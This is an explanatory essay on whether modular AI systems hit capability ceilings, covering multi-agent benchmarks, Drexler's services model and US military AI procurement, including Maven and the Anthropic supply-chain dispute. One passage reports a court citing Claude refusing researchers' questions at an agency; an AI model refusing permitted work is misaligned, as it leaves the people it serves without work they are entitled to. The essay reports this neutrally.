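Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) makes the case for building from stable parts with a story about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

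Let $p$ be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds any one part, and $E_n$ the expected number of steps to finish an assembly of $n$ parts. He first has to get $n-1$ parts together, then take one more step, and with probability $p$ he loses everything and begins again. So

$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + pE_n, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E_n = \frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}.$$

With a 1% chance of interruption at each step, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 1,170. He has 111 assemblies to complete (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), each made of ten pieces, so he would need 1,110 steps even without interruptions.

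That makes Hora about 2,000 times faster. Simon estimated 4,000, though he warned against taking the number seriously. He counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, which is roughly how many Hora loses when the phone interrupts him. But about nine in ten attempts succeed and take all ten steps, so the average is about 9.6, and correcting this roughly halves Simon's figure.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one interruption per thousand parts, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120. With no interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster. Stable parts are therefore most valuable to builders who often lose unfinished work. The story is also only about how quickly a watch gets finished, since Hora's watches don't keep better time than Tempus's.

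Simon also described when a system really does divide into parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside each part are strong and those between parts are weak but not negligible. Over short periods, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, it depends on them only through some total or average. His example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. After a few hours, all the cubicles in a room have the same temperature but the rooms still differ, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe temperatures throughout the building.

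People can also improve such a system one part at a time. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. This works only because each dial's correct setting doesn't depend on the settings of the others.

### What interfaces cost

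In Simon's building, an interface that reports one temperature per room carries almost all the information that matters. If designers draw the boundaries between parts in the wrong places, the parts require far more information about each other than the interface carries.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard theorem of information theory to this problem. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that one part knows about the problem, and $M$ the message that it passes on. Because the part produces $M$ from $C$ alone,

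$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Anyone who has $C$ could write the message and then do whatever its recipient would have done, so having $C$ can never be worse than having $M$. For instance, if a speech translator first turns the sound into a transcript, it loses the tone of voice that showed the speaker was joking. Improving the part that translates the transcript won't bring the tone back.

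The theorem assumes that whoever holds $C$ makes the best possible use of it. Real language models often miss details in a long and muddled text, so a good summary can help them even though it contains less information.

Errors also build up from part to part. If each of ten stages works 95% of the time, and the whole succeeds only when every stage does, it succeeds $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time. To reach 95% overall, each stage would have to be about 99.5% reliable. This assumes that failures are independent and that none are caught. If a check at each stage caught four failures in five and the stage got one more try, the whole would succeed about 89% of the time. The same calculation applies to a unified system that works through ten steps, but at step seven it can still use the evidence from step one, while stage seven of a modular system may have only what stage six passed on.

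Finally, the best individual parts may not work best together. Suppose a self-driving car's vision team has to choose between two modules. One detects 98% of all objects but does poorly on those directly ahead, while the other detects 95% overall and almost everything in the car's path. If the team's target is overall accuracy, it would choose the first, and the car would be less safe. End-to-end training avoids this by adjusting all the parts at once to improve the final result.

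### Translation and chess

Google's translation service is a well-documented case of end-to-end training replacing a pipeline that engineers had divided into parts. The pipeline had components for translating short phrases, reordering them and judging whether the result sounded fluent. Engineers built these separately and then adjusted how much weight each one got. In 2016, Google began replacing the old system with a single neural network trained on pairs of sentences. Google reported that the new system made 60% fewer errors on average in a comparison by human raters, which used simple, isolated sentences.

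The new system also used neural networks far more heavily and needed much more computation, so the comparison isn't a clean test of modularity. The result does fit the researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which says that general methods using more computation tend to beat designs built on human insight. The old boundaries were also badly placed, since the right translation of a phrase often depends on words at the other end of the sentence.

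Modular design has held up much better in chess. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has two main parts: a search that explores possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation that judges the positions they lead to. The interface between them is very narrow, since the evaluation takes in a position and returns a single number. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to the evaluation, which made the program considerably stronger without a new kind of search.

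Researchers at Google DeepMind later tried to do without the search. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations, using positions from ten million games, and used its predictions to choose moves directly. In 2024 they reported that it had reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster strength, but was still weaker than Stockfish. Chess suits a division between search and evaluation because a position contains nearly everything that matters for the rest of the game, and the search needs only one number per position to compare them.

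### Could general intelligence consist of specialists?

The most developed proposal for a modular route to general intelligence is Comprehensive AI Services, from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which argues for many bounded services over one unified agent. Drexler's slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), describe how such a system could grow. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. Automating them speeds up the creation of new services, until the collection can supply a service for almost any task. Drexler defines general intelligence as this ability to develop new services.

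If Drexler is right, modularity does not limit how far a system can grow, because a system that lacks a part can build it. He also argued that a single agent able to do everything would need much the same division of labour inside it, though the division would be harder to see.

The strongest reply to Drexler is the progress of language models since his report. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 a month later, and the models that followed learned to translate, summarise and write programs from one general course of training, without anyone building those abilities as separate services. In 2023 Drexler accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a general system would be too complex, though he did not think it decisive. He pointed out that people still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions. This is a good defence of his account of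 how people use AI, but a weaker one of his account of how they build it. In a race, the developer with the best general model can turn it into many services, and rivals with only narrow services have no easy way to combine them into a general model.

*AGIs as collectives* describes a possibility between Drexler's model and a single agent. The collective's members are much alike, perhaps identical at first, and each is generally intelligent, so any of them can take on several roles. There is little fixed specialisation, and general ability doesn't have to emerge from combining narrow abilities.

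The blogger titotal made a more practical case for modular AGI on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. ChatGPT was then so bad at chess that it often made illegal moves, but anyone could fix this by letting Stockfish, a chess program that only makes legal moves, choose the moves instead. Specialists are efficient because they are built entirely for one job. Even a very powerful general system might use Stockfish if asked to win at chess. A company would also have good reason to rent another firm's specialist, because the owner has already paid for the data, training and testing.

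Titotal's main example has held up less well. The post compared two ways to generate video essays automatically. One was to train a single network on existing videos, which titotal thought would produce garbled nonsense. The other was to connect separate programs for the script, the voice and the pictures. In 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generates short video clips with matching speech and sound. A full video essay still needs a script and some assembly, but the sound and pictures no longer always need separate programs. Titotal had conceded that expertise in one field may transfer to another and that a rigid structure may miss methods a generalist would find. A general model with a few specialist tools keeps many of the benefits of both designs, but its performance on anything the tools don't cover depends on the model.

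Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI, base much of their case on cost. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each job to the right one. Developers also give agents different tools and instructions, which makes them better at some jobs and often worse at others. Communication standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent let these agents find and use each other's skills. General ability will come later if connecting agents stays expensive, because the network will stay sparse. It could appear suddenly if connecting them becomes nearly free, or if somebody introduces a much better way of dividing up the work.

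The argument about cost explains why businesses would use many agents, but not why the agents together could do things that the best single model can't. A company that sends easy questions to a cheap model saves money, but it can't answer harder questions than it could before. Researchers can test whether a group of agents can do more than its best member.

### Do teams of agents beat single agents?

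The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. On each task, it compared a single agent with four kinds of team: one whose members worked independently, one with a coordinator, one in which all the members talked to each other, and one that combined the last two. All had the same tools, instructions and overall limit on work. The table shows the change in average score relative to the single agent for five of the tasks. Results on the sixth, working at a computer's command line, were mixed.

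| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on websites | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The finance tasks divided naturally, since one agent could read regulatory filings while another searched the news, but the Minecraft tasks didn't. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which any agent could look up instantly, another to check an inventory that all of them could see, and a third to make the wall.

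Tomašev and colleagues used a financial report as their example of work that a group can do but its members can't do alone, and Kim and colleagues found the largest benefit from teams in finance. But single agents could still do some of the work in finance, averaging 35% compared with 63% for the best teams.

Kim and colleagues also found that using a team of agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If this is generally true, it is a serious problem for the patchwork view, because combining agents would help less as the agents improved. But the evidence for the threshold is fairly weak. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that the effect behind it is not statistically significant under a stricter correction, and that Kim and colleagues offer it as a practical rule, not a universal law.

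Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold, against about 4-fold for teams with a coordinator. Those figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams' task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

Tran and Kiela tested their theoretical argument on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on "thinking tokens", the text a model generates while working out an answer. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42% and the best kind of team 39%. At 10,000 tokens the gap had almost closed. The single agent was best or statistically tied at every limit except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. Teams did better when the researchers damaged the text the agents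 had to read. With 70% of it replaced by random words, a team that worked in steps clearly beat the single agent. This fits the theory, since an agent that can't use all of its text well loses less by passing on a summary.

Unfair comparisons explain much of the enthusiasm for teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviews nine studies and breaks down one of them, a debate experiment by Choi and colleagues. One agent answering once was right 67.0% of the time. Five agents who debated were right 71.5% of the time, so debate seemed to help. But a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had exchanged a word, was right 74.7% of the time. The benefit had come from asking five times, and the debate lost some of it. Across the nine studies, teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents that could also sample repeatedly or had a matched budget.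 (The nine include Kim and colleagues' study and Tran and Kiela's, so this average is not independent confirmation of them.)

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages add no information about the answer when all the agents start with the same evidence. Messages can add a great deal when the evidence is divided. Suppose each of three agents has seen one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two agents know nothing about the answer even if they pool what they saw, but all three together are certain of it. But dividing the evidence is not enough. In a test that gave agents different clues, debates using an open-weight model did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

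Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three copies of the same model on customer service, using about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the team, one copy planned and talked to the customer, one worked with the database, and one advised on company policy. In the main analysis, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. When the researchers removed the team's usage limit, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

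That team had a serious design fault, because the planner never received the descriptions of the database tools. About three quarters of its orders to change a record weren't carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it, so their result is weak evidence about well-designed teams. The design does illustrate an interface that leaves out something the parts need.

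A general rule may explain these results. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models the choice between using a single computation budget to strengthen one agent and using it to run more agents. It assumes that a single agent improves with extra computation according to a power law with exponent $\beta$. When $\beta$ is large, giving one agent more computation improves it quickly, but when $\beta$ is small, adding agents works better, provided they can combine their work without losing too much of it.

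None of these experiments shows a ceiling on performance. In Kim and colleagues' data, the average performance of all five designs rose as the underlying models improved. Tran and Kiela compared successive versions of Google's Gemini and found that both the single agent and the team improved, with the team usually slightly behind. Over the range tested, division looks more like a handicap that depends on the task than a limit on progress. But the agents were copies of one general model and could send each other any text. Separately designed parts that exchange only fixed kinds of data could do much worse.

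### Why mixture-of-experts models don't count

Despite their name, "mixture of experts" models are not modular in the sense that matters here. Developers train all the experts together with the router that chooses among them, to reduce a single overall error, rather than designing each expert separately or deciding what it should know. Each expert passes on a long list of numbers whose meaning develops during training, so the interface adapts along with the parts.

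The experts' specialities often make little sense to people either. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious link between particular experts and subjects such as biology or philosophy. A developer couldn't replace an expert with one from another company's model, because the rest of the network wouldn't be able to use its output. Therefore, neither the success of these models nor any limits they may have is evidence of how well separately built parts work together.

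### When modularity would impose a ceiling

The interfaces between the parts of a modular system limit how much improving the parts can help. Suppose that in 8% of cases the right decision depends on something the interface leaves out. Better parts can then raise the system's accuracy to at most 92%, plus any lucky guesses. This limit lasts only under certain conditions.

Missing information limits the system only if it matters for the task, which it mostly doesn't in chess. The people in charge must also be unable or unwilling to change the interface. In an ordinary software company, an engineer who noticed the problem would add the missing information to the message, and the system could improve further. Finally, the limit lasts only if no part can take over the whole job. If one part is a general model, its owners can give it the raw data and remove the other parts, much as Google did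 with its translation pipeline.

A system that grows by adding stages can also be limited by how reliable each stage is. If each stage is 95% reliable and the whole system has to work at least half the time, it can have at most 13 stages. At 99.5% reliability, it can have 138. This limit holds only if the builders can't make the stages more reliable or add checks between them.

A modular system can keep improving and still lose a race to a unified one that improves faster, so losing would not show that modular systems stop growing. A lasting limit is most likely where contracts or regulations, such as military procurement rules, keep the interfaces between parts the same for decades and nobody has the authority to change them.

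## Are military AI systems too modular to grow past a certain stage?

Modular design can hold back a particular weapon for years, but it doesn't limit how advanced an armed force's AI can become, because the force can buy general models built by others. The US military already does this on a large scale. In late 2026, its access to the best AI depended more on how quickly it could get new models onto secret networks, and whether it could agree terms with the companies that make them, than on modular design.

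### The argument for a ceiling

Nobody seems to have published the argument in full. The most plausible version has four steps:

1. Armed forces divide their AI among many separate systems, according to mission, supplier, secrecy and safety approval.
2. These divisions prevent the systems from training on one another's data, so none of them develops general ability.
3. Armed forces have no other way to get general AI.
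4. Military AI therefore stalls somewhere below AGI.

The conclusion depends on armed forces having no other source of general AI, which is also the weakest part of the argument.

### How divided is military AI?

The US military's AI is divided. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that the Department of Defense had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. A central office sets policy on responsible AI, and the services and agencies carry it out.

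The military uses of AI have little in common. *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes several that GAO examined. The army plans to give its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle sensors that detect and track enemy drones. Special Operations Command is developing CHAOS, a system that would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together. The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents for small units that have lost contact with headquarters.

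But counting uses makes military AI look more divided than it is, since a single language model could serve dozens of them. Cyber Command, for example, is working on agents that would use a language model to bring information from many sources into one interface.

### What the law on modular weapons requires

US law requires modular design in the largest weapons programmes that have passed one of two early approval stages since January 2019, according to CustomsMobile's *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs; definitions*, a copy of the statute. Congress later extended the requirement to other defence programmes as far as practicable. According to the amendment's text on Wifcon, a website about government contracts, the purposes are step-by-step development, competition, innovation and interoperability.

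A military aircraft may fly for forty years, but its electronics are out of date in five or ten. If the original manufacturer controls how the radar connects to the rest of the aircraft, nobody else can supply the next radar, so the manufacturer can charge more for it.

The law therefore regulates the connections. According to the Defense Standardization Program's *Modular Open Systems Approach (MOSA)*, a programme must divide the weapon into major components with defined interfaces and check that the interfaces follow widely used standards, if suitable ones exist. Otherwise the supplier must deliver an exact description of the interface, including the rules for passing values through it. According to Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 10*, the government must also arrange to get the intellectual property rights it needs in the interfaces, unless the programme shows that a modular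 approach isn't practicable. The definition published on GovInfo, the government's publishing service, lets the programme's own officer decide how finely to divide the weapon.

The interfaces between a weapon's components can leave out useful information, as in any modular system. For example, if a radar passes on only a list of objects, a target-recognition program elsewhere on the aircraft can't use faint patterns in the raw echoes that might distinguish a decoy from a missile.

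This is a real limit, but the law doesn't make it permanent. The government can change an interface more easily when it owns rights in it. The law also lets suppliers put a large neural network inside a component, or replace one network with a better one. The law's main purpose is to make parts replaceable, which helps a system keep improving.

Standards can still become hard to change because they are widely used. Once twenty suppliers build to the same interface, adding one item to a message may require all twenty to modify and retest their products. An old interface can then stay in use long after engineers have noticed what it leaves out.

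### How secrecy divides the data

The US military keeps unclassified, secret and top-secret information on separate networks. Moving data to a more secret network is fairly easy, but moving it back down requires a review. Within each level, some information is available only to people who need it for their work.

This makes it difficult to train one model on all the data. The training would have to happen at the highest level of secrecy involved. Because models can reproduce pieces of their training data, the cautious choice is to keep the finished model equally secret, but then most of the people it could help can't use it.

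Combining data can also create new secrets. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports an example from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software. In it, an AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment reports and deployment plans, each properly protected. When somebody asks which units will struggle to be ready over the next 60 days, the answer is a list of the army's weak points that no single document contained.

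The military is trying to make its data easier to share, but some of this work is at an early stage. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and maintains Air Force equipment, plans to standardise its data across levels of secrecy. According to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, the command will first spend about six months listing the data and AI it has.

Secrecy prevents military systems from learning from one another, but dividing military data this way mainly limits how much a model can learn about war. General ability has not depended on military data, since developers can train a general language model without any radar recordings.

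Even with a perfectly unified database, a single all-purpose military system would face the same shortage of training data as a modular one. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* points out that commercial AI relies on plentiful data and many chances to train, while wars are rare, confusing and different from one another.

### Why safety approval slows retraining

Weapons software has to pass tests before use. If engineers rewrite one function in an ordinary program, they can often show that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a neural network may change billions of parameters at once, so old test results are a much weaker guide to the new version. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons therefore requires new testing when machine learning changes how a system operates.

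As a result, developers freeze the model and update it occasionally. If a full round of tests takes a year, the weapon always runs a model at least a year old.

Some conditions are also impossible to test. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew out to navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile attack would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs, and the enemy could change its decoys on the day.

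Parnas's objection that nobody could test such a system against a real attack is a strong reason to doubt some ambitious weapons. But it would apply equally to one giant neural network.

### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The US military has tried before to assemble machine intelligence from separately developed parts. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, began a programme called Strategic Computing. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, on top of its normal computing budget, and won the money partly by warning Congress about Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is a history of the programme. *ARPA and SCI*, a 2018 review on Gwern Branwen's website, quotes the book at length and disputes parts of it.

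DARPA drew the plan as a pyramid, with each layer relying on those beneath it.

| Layer, from the top | What DARPA wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Military applications | A self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a battle planner | The vehicle fell far short; planning software proved useful |
| Machine intelligence | Vision, speech, language and expert systems | Speech recognition advanced; the general-purpose expert system failed |
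| Computer designs | Machines with many processors working in parallel | A lasting success |
| Chips | Faster silicon, and chips made of gallium arsenide | Silicon kept improving; gallium arsenide stayed in a niche |
| Shared services | Cheap, quick manufacture of experimental chips | Researchers could get a chip within two months for a few hundred dollars |

Each application was a demonstration project for one of the three main services. The army's Autonomous Land Vehicle would drive itself, the air force's Pilot's Associate would advise a fighter pilot in combat, and the navy's Battle Management system would help commanders judge a situation and plan a response. Vision research mainly served the vehicle, speech recognition served the Pilot's Associate and Battle Management, and work on written language mostly served Battle Management.

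All three needed expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, such as "if the engine is overheating, reduce power". DARPA wanted one version that could serve every application. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA planned for 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second.

The computers became fast enough, but the expert systems didn't scale. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a well-known medical program, had taken 20 person-years to produce, and at that pace 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. The number of possible interactions between rules also grew much faster than the number of rules. About four years into the programme, DARPA was preparing to end its contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, the two companies developing the general system. The application teams had to rely on more specialised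 software of their own.

The vehicle had many other problems. When engineers gave it a camera that could turn with the road, it veered from side to side until it drove off the road. They fixed the software, but the 40-pound camera then stripped its gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly. Shadows, patches of asphalt and sunlight on polished pebbles all confused the vision system. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had public demonstrations to pass, so it increasingly built what the next demonstration required instead of more general abilities. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on roads but was so specialised that its developers couldn't test it in a car park.

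Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme produced good components but "failed for want of connection". One missing part left the parts above it without something they depended on, but this isn't strong support for the modularity argument, because a unified design would almost certainly have failed as well. *ARPA and SCI* attributes the failure to the technology of the time, and notes that neural networks, which later solved many of the vehicle's problems, would have needed computers and datasets thousands of times larger. The vehicle's drift towards narrow skills is better evidence for the argument, because it shows how a military programme with fixed demonstrations can push engineers away from generality, even when generality is the official goal.

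Roland and Shiman's book tells the story largely through DARPA's managers and their changing plans. The review, *ARPA and SCI*, gives the managers less weight, arguing that none of them could have made expert systems scale and that Roland and Shiman reluctantly admit this in their closing chapters.

Writers on the period also disagree about how much the programme achieved. Frederick Hayes-Roth, an expert-systems researcher, thought such systems had won a permanent place in industry, while Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, considered them little more than elaborate reminder lists. Roland and Shiman report that DART, a planning tool from the programme, saved more money on logistics in the 1991 Gulf War than all of Strategic Computing had cost. Victor Reis, a director of DARPA, went further and claimed that DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within months, though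 he had an obvious interest in saying so. If either claim is right, a collection of narrow tools can be well worth having even if it never becomes a general intelligence.

### Project Maven

Project Maven began with narrow tools of the kind that Strategic Computing had struggled to get beyond. The Pentagon founded it in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and its first programs searched the footage for objects such as vehicles. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

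The best public account of what followed is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Palantir connected the image programs to other sources of information, many of which used incompatible formats. Before then, analysts had sometimes worked from printouts collected from terminals in different places. By 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources and showed the results on one map. Users could select a target on the map, compare the available weapons and order a strike.

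Maven replaced other software as it grew. The Pentagon's AI chief put the number of earlier systems at "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Palantir then added a general language model, announcing in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Users could ask questions in ordinary English, and the model could look for patterns across thousands of detections made at different times. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from the image programs. CSIS also cites an exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq War.

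These figures come largely from people close to the system, and they measure speed and staffing, not whether the targets were correct. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a modular military system must stop growing. Maven improved because engineers connected its parts, and again later when they added a general model.

Maven still has the weaknesses of a modular system. If the language model receives only the image programs' detections, it can't identify a missile launcher they missed. Engineers could fix this by giving the original images to a model that can process them.

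The Pentagon has since committed to Maven for the long term. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials in March to make it a programme of record, which gives it a more stable place in the budget. NATO's version became fully operational in June, with approval for use on classified networks (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

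### Buying a general model

The main objection to the modularity argument is that a military can adopt models developed elsewhere. For Maven, the Pentagon did not have to develop a language model from its image programs, because Anthropic had already made one for other customers.

The Pentagon has since bought from nearly every leading American AI developer. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for combat, intelligence, logistics and decision-making, and those prototypes became the basis of tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

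The department offers commercial models for everyday work through a portal called GenAI.mil. Almost 1.7 million people had used it by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Armed forces can adapt models as well as rent them. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that the Pentagon's agreement with Nvidia centres on its open Nemotron models, which military engineers can inspect and modify. They could train such a model further on secret data, using their own computers, without building its general abilities from scratch.

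The military does get new models late, but a delay isn't a ceiling. Let $F(t)$ be the ability of the best commercial model at time $t$, and $D$ the time the military needs to approve a model and install it. The military's best model then has ability

$$M(t) = F(t-D).$$

If the delay $D$ stays the same, military AI keeps improving for as long as commercial AI does. It would stall while commercial AI advanced only if the delay kept growing, and lately the delay has shrunk. According to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, companies new to the work said that getting onto secret and top-secret networks used to take 18 months or longer and now takes less than three months. With an 18-month delay, soldiers would have been using models older than many that anyone could download.

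Military staff may also have a capable model but be unable to use it well. One official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official couldn't build agents or connect the model to an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, and other users had more freedom. MeriTalk reports that an army team at Fort Campbell built an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. But if a model isn't connected to the files and programs people work with, much of its ability is wasted, and buying a better model won't solve this form of the modularity problem.

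Lindsay's argument about data also applies to a model that a military buys. He expects armed forces to use AI mostly where war resembles ordinary administration, and much of the work on GenAI.mil fits this description. Maven's role in targeting fits his expectation less well, though finding vehicles in satellite pictures is a military task with unusually plentiful data.

### When the supplier objects

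A military that buys AI from a company depends on that company's terms, as the Pentagon found in 2026. Until early that year, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network, according to *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026). Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to remove the restrictions.

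The Pentagon's position followed from its new AI strategy. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to adopt AI faster and to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. Unlike a narrow program for spotting tanks, a general model brings its developer's restrictions into every system that uses it.

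In March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. A court in California overturned one declaration in August, finding it unconstitutional retaliation. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the judges thought it reasonable to fear a refusal during a military operation. Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

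Meanwhile, the Pentagon replaced Claude. In May it announced agreements to use AI from seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, on classified networks. Under Secretary Emil Michael told Vincent that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better. But Republic World had reported in May that Pentagon staff were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered superior. Michael was defending his own department's decision, so his account of users' preferences is fairly weak evidence.

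The replacement worked partly because Maven was modular. Palantir had put the language model behind an interface, so engineers could replace it without rebuilding the maps, the data connections or the image programs. The change still took months because engineers had to integrate each model with protected systems. But a military that relied on a single model for everything would have had no comparable way to change suppliers.

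### What is known about China

There is much less public evidence about China's military AI, but it also suggests that the military adapts general models. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's main research academy, had turned an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama into ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. In 2025, Reuters found about a dozen military procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek models. These notices indicate what military units wanted, but not what they received or how well it worked.

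China's armed forces may well have similar trouble connecting their systems. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare and found that Chinese defence experts were worried about data, communications networks and testing. Outsiders can't tell how far China has since solved these problems, or how long its military takes to put a new model into service.

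### Which version of the claim survives

The claim is most convincing when applied to individual systems. A missile seeker with a fixed interface, secret training data and a long approval process may stop improving until somebody redesigns it, and some systems will be retired before then.

The claim that military-led AI research won't grow past a certain stage is also plausible, but for reasons that have little to do with modularity. The Pentagon's four AI contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $800 million together, or little more than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue a year later. Commercial developers have far more money for training general models than these contracts provide, and most of their customers are civilians. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Superintelligence Office in November, but UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* reports that the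 office's mission stayed the same. A government could close the funding gap by paying for a very large project of its own.

The case for a ceiling on military access to advanced AI is weak. Suppliers can refuse, courts can intervene and approvals can take too long, but a government with several domestic developers has alternatives, and a government with none can adapt an open-weight model. Forecasters therefore have some reason to doubt that an armed force will build AGI first, but very little reason to expect armed forces to go without it once someone else has built it.

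## Can anyone forecast which architecture will win?

Forecasters can usually predict which architecture will lead in a year or two, because the biggest developers commit to a design long before they release a model. Over longer periods, some researchers have correctly backed a broad family of methods, usually without knowing when it would win, but hardly anyone has predicted a particular design.

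### Japan's bet on logic

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry chose an architecture for AI, parallel computers that reasoned by formal logic, and funded ten years of work on it through the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. DARPA used the project to alarm Congress. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

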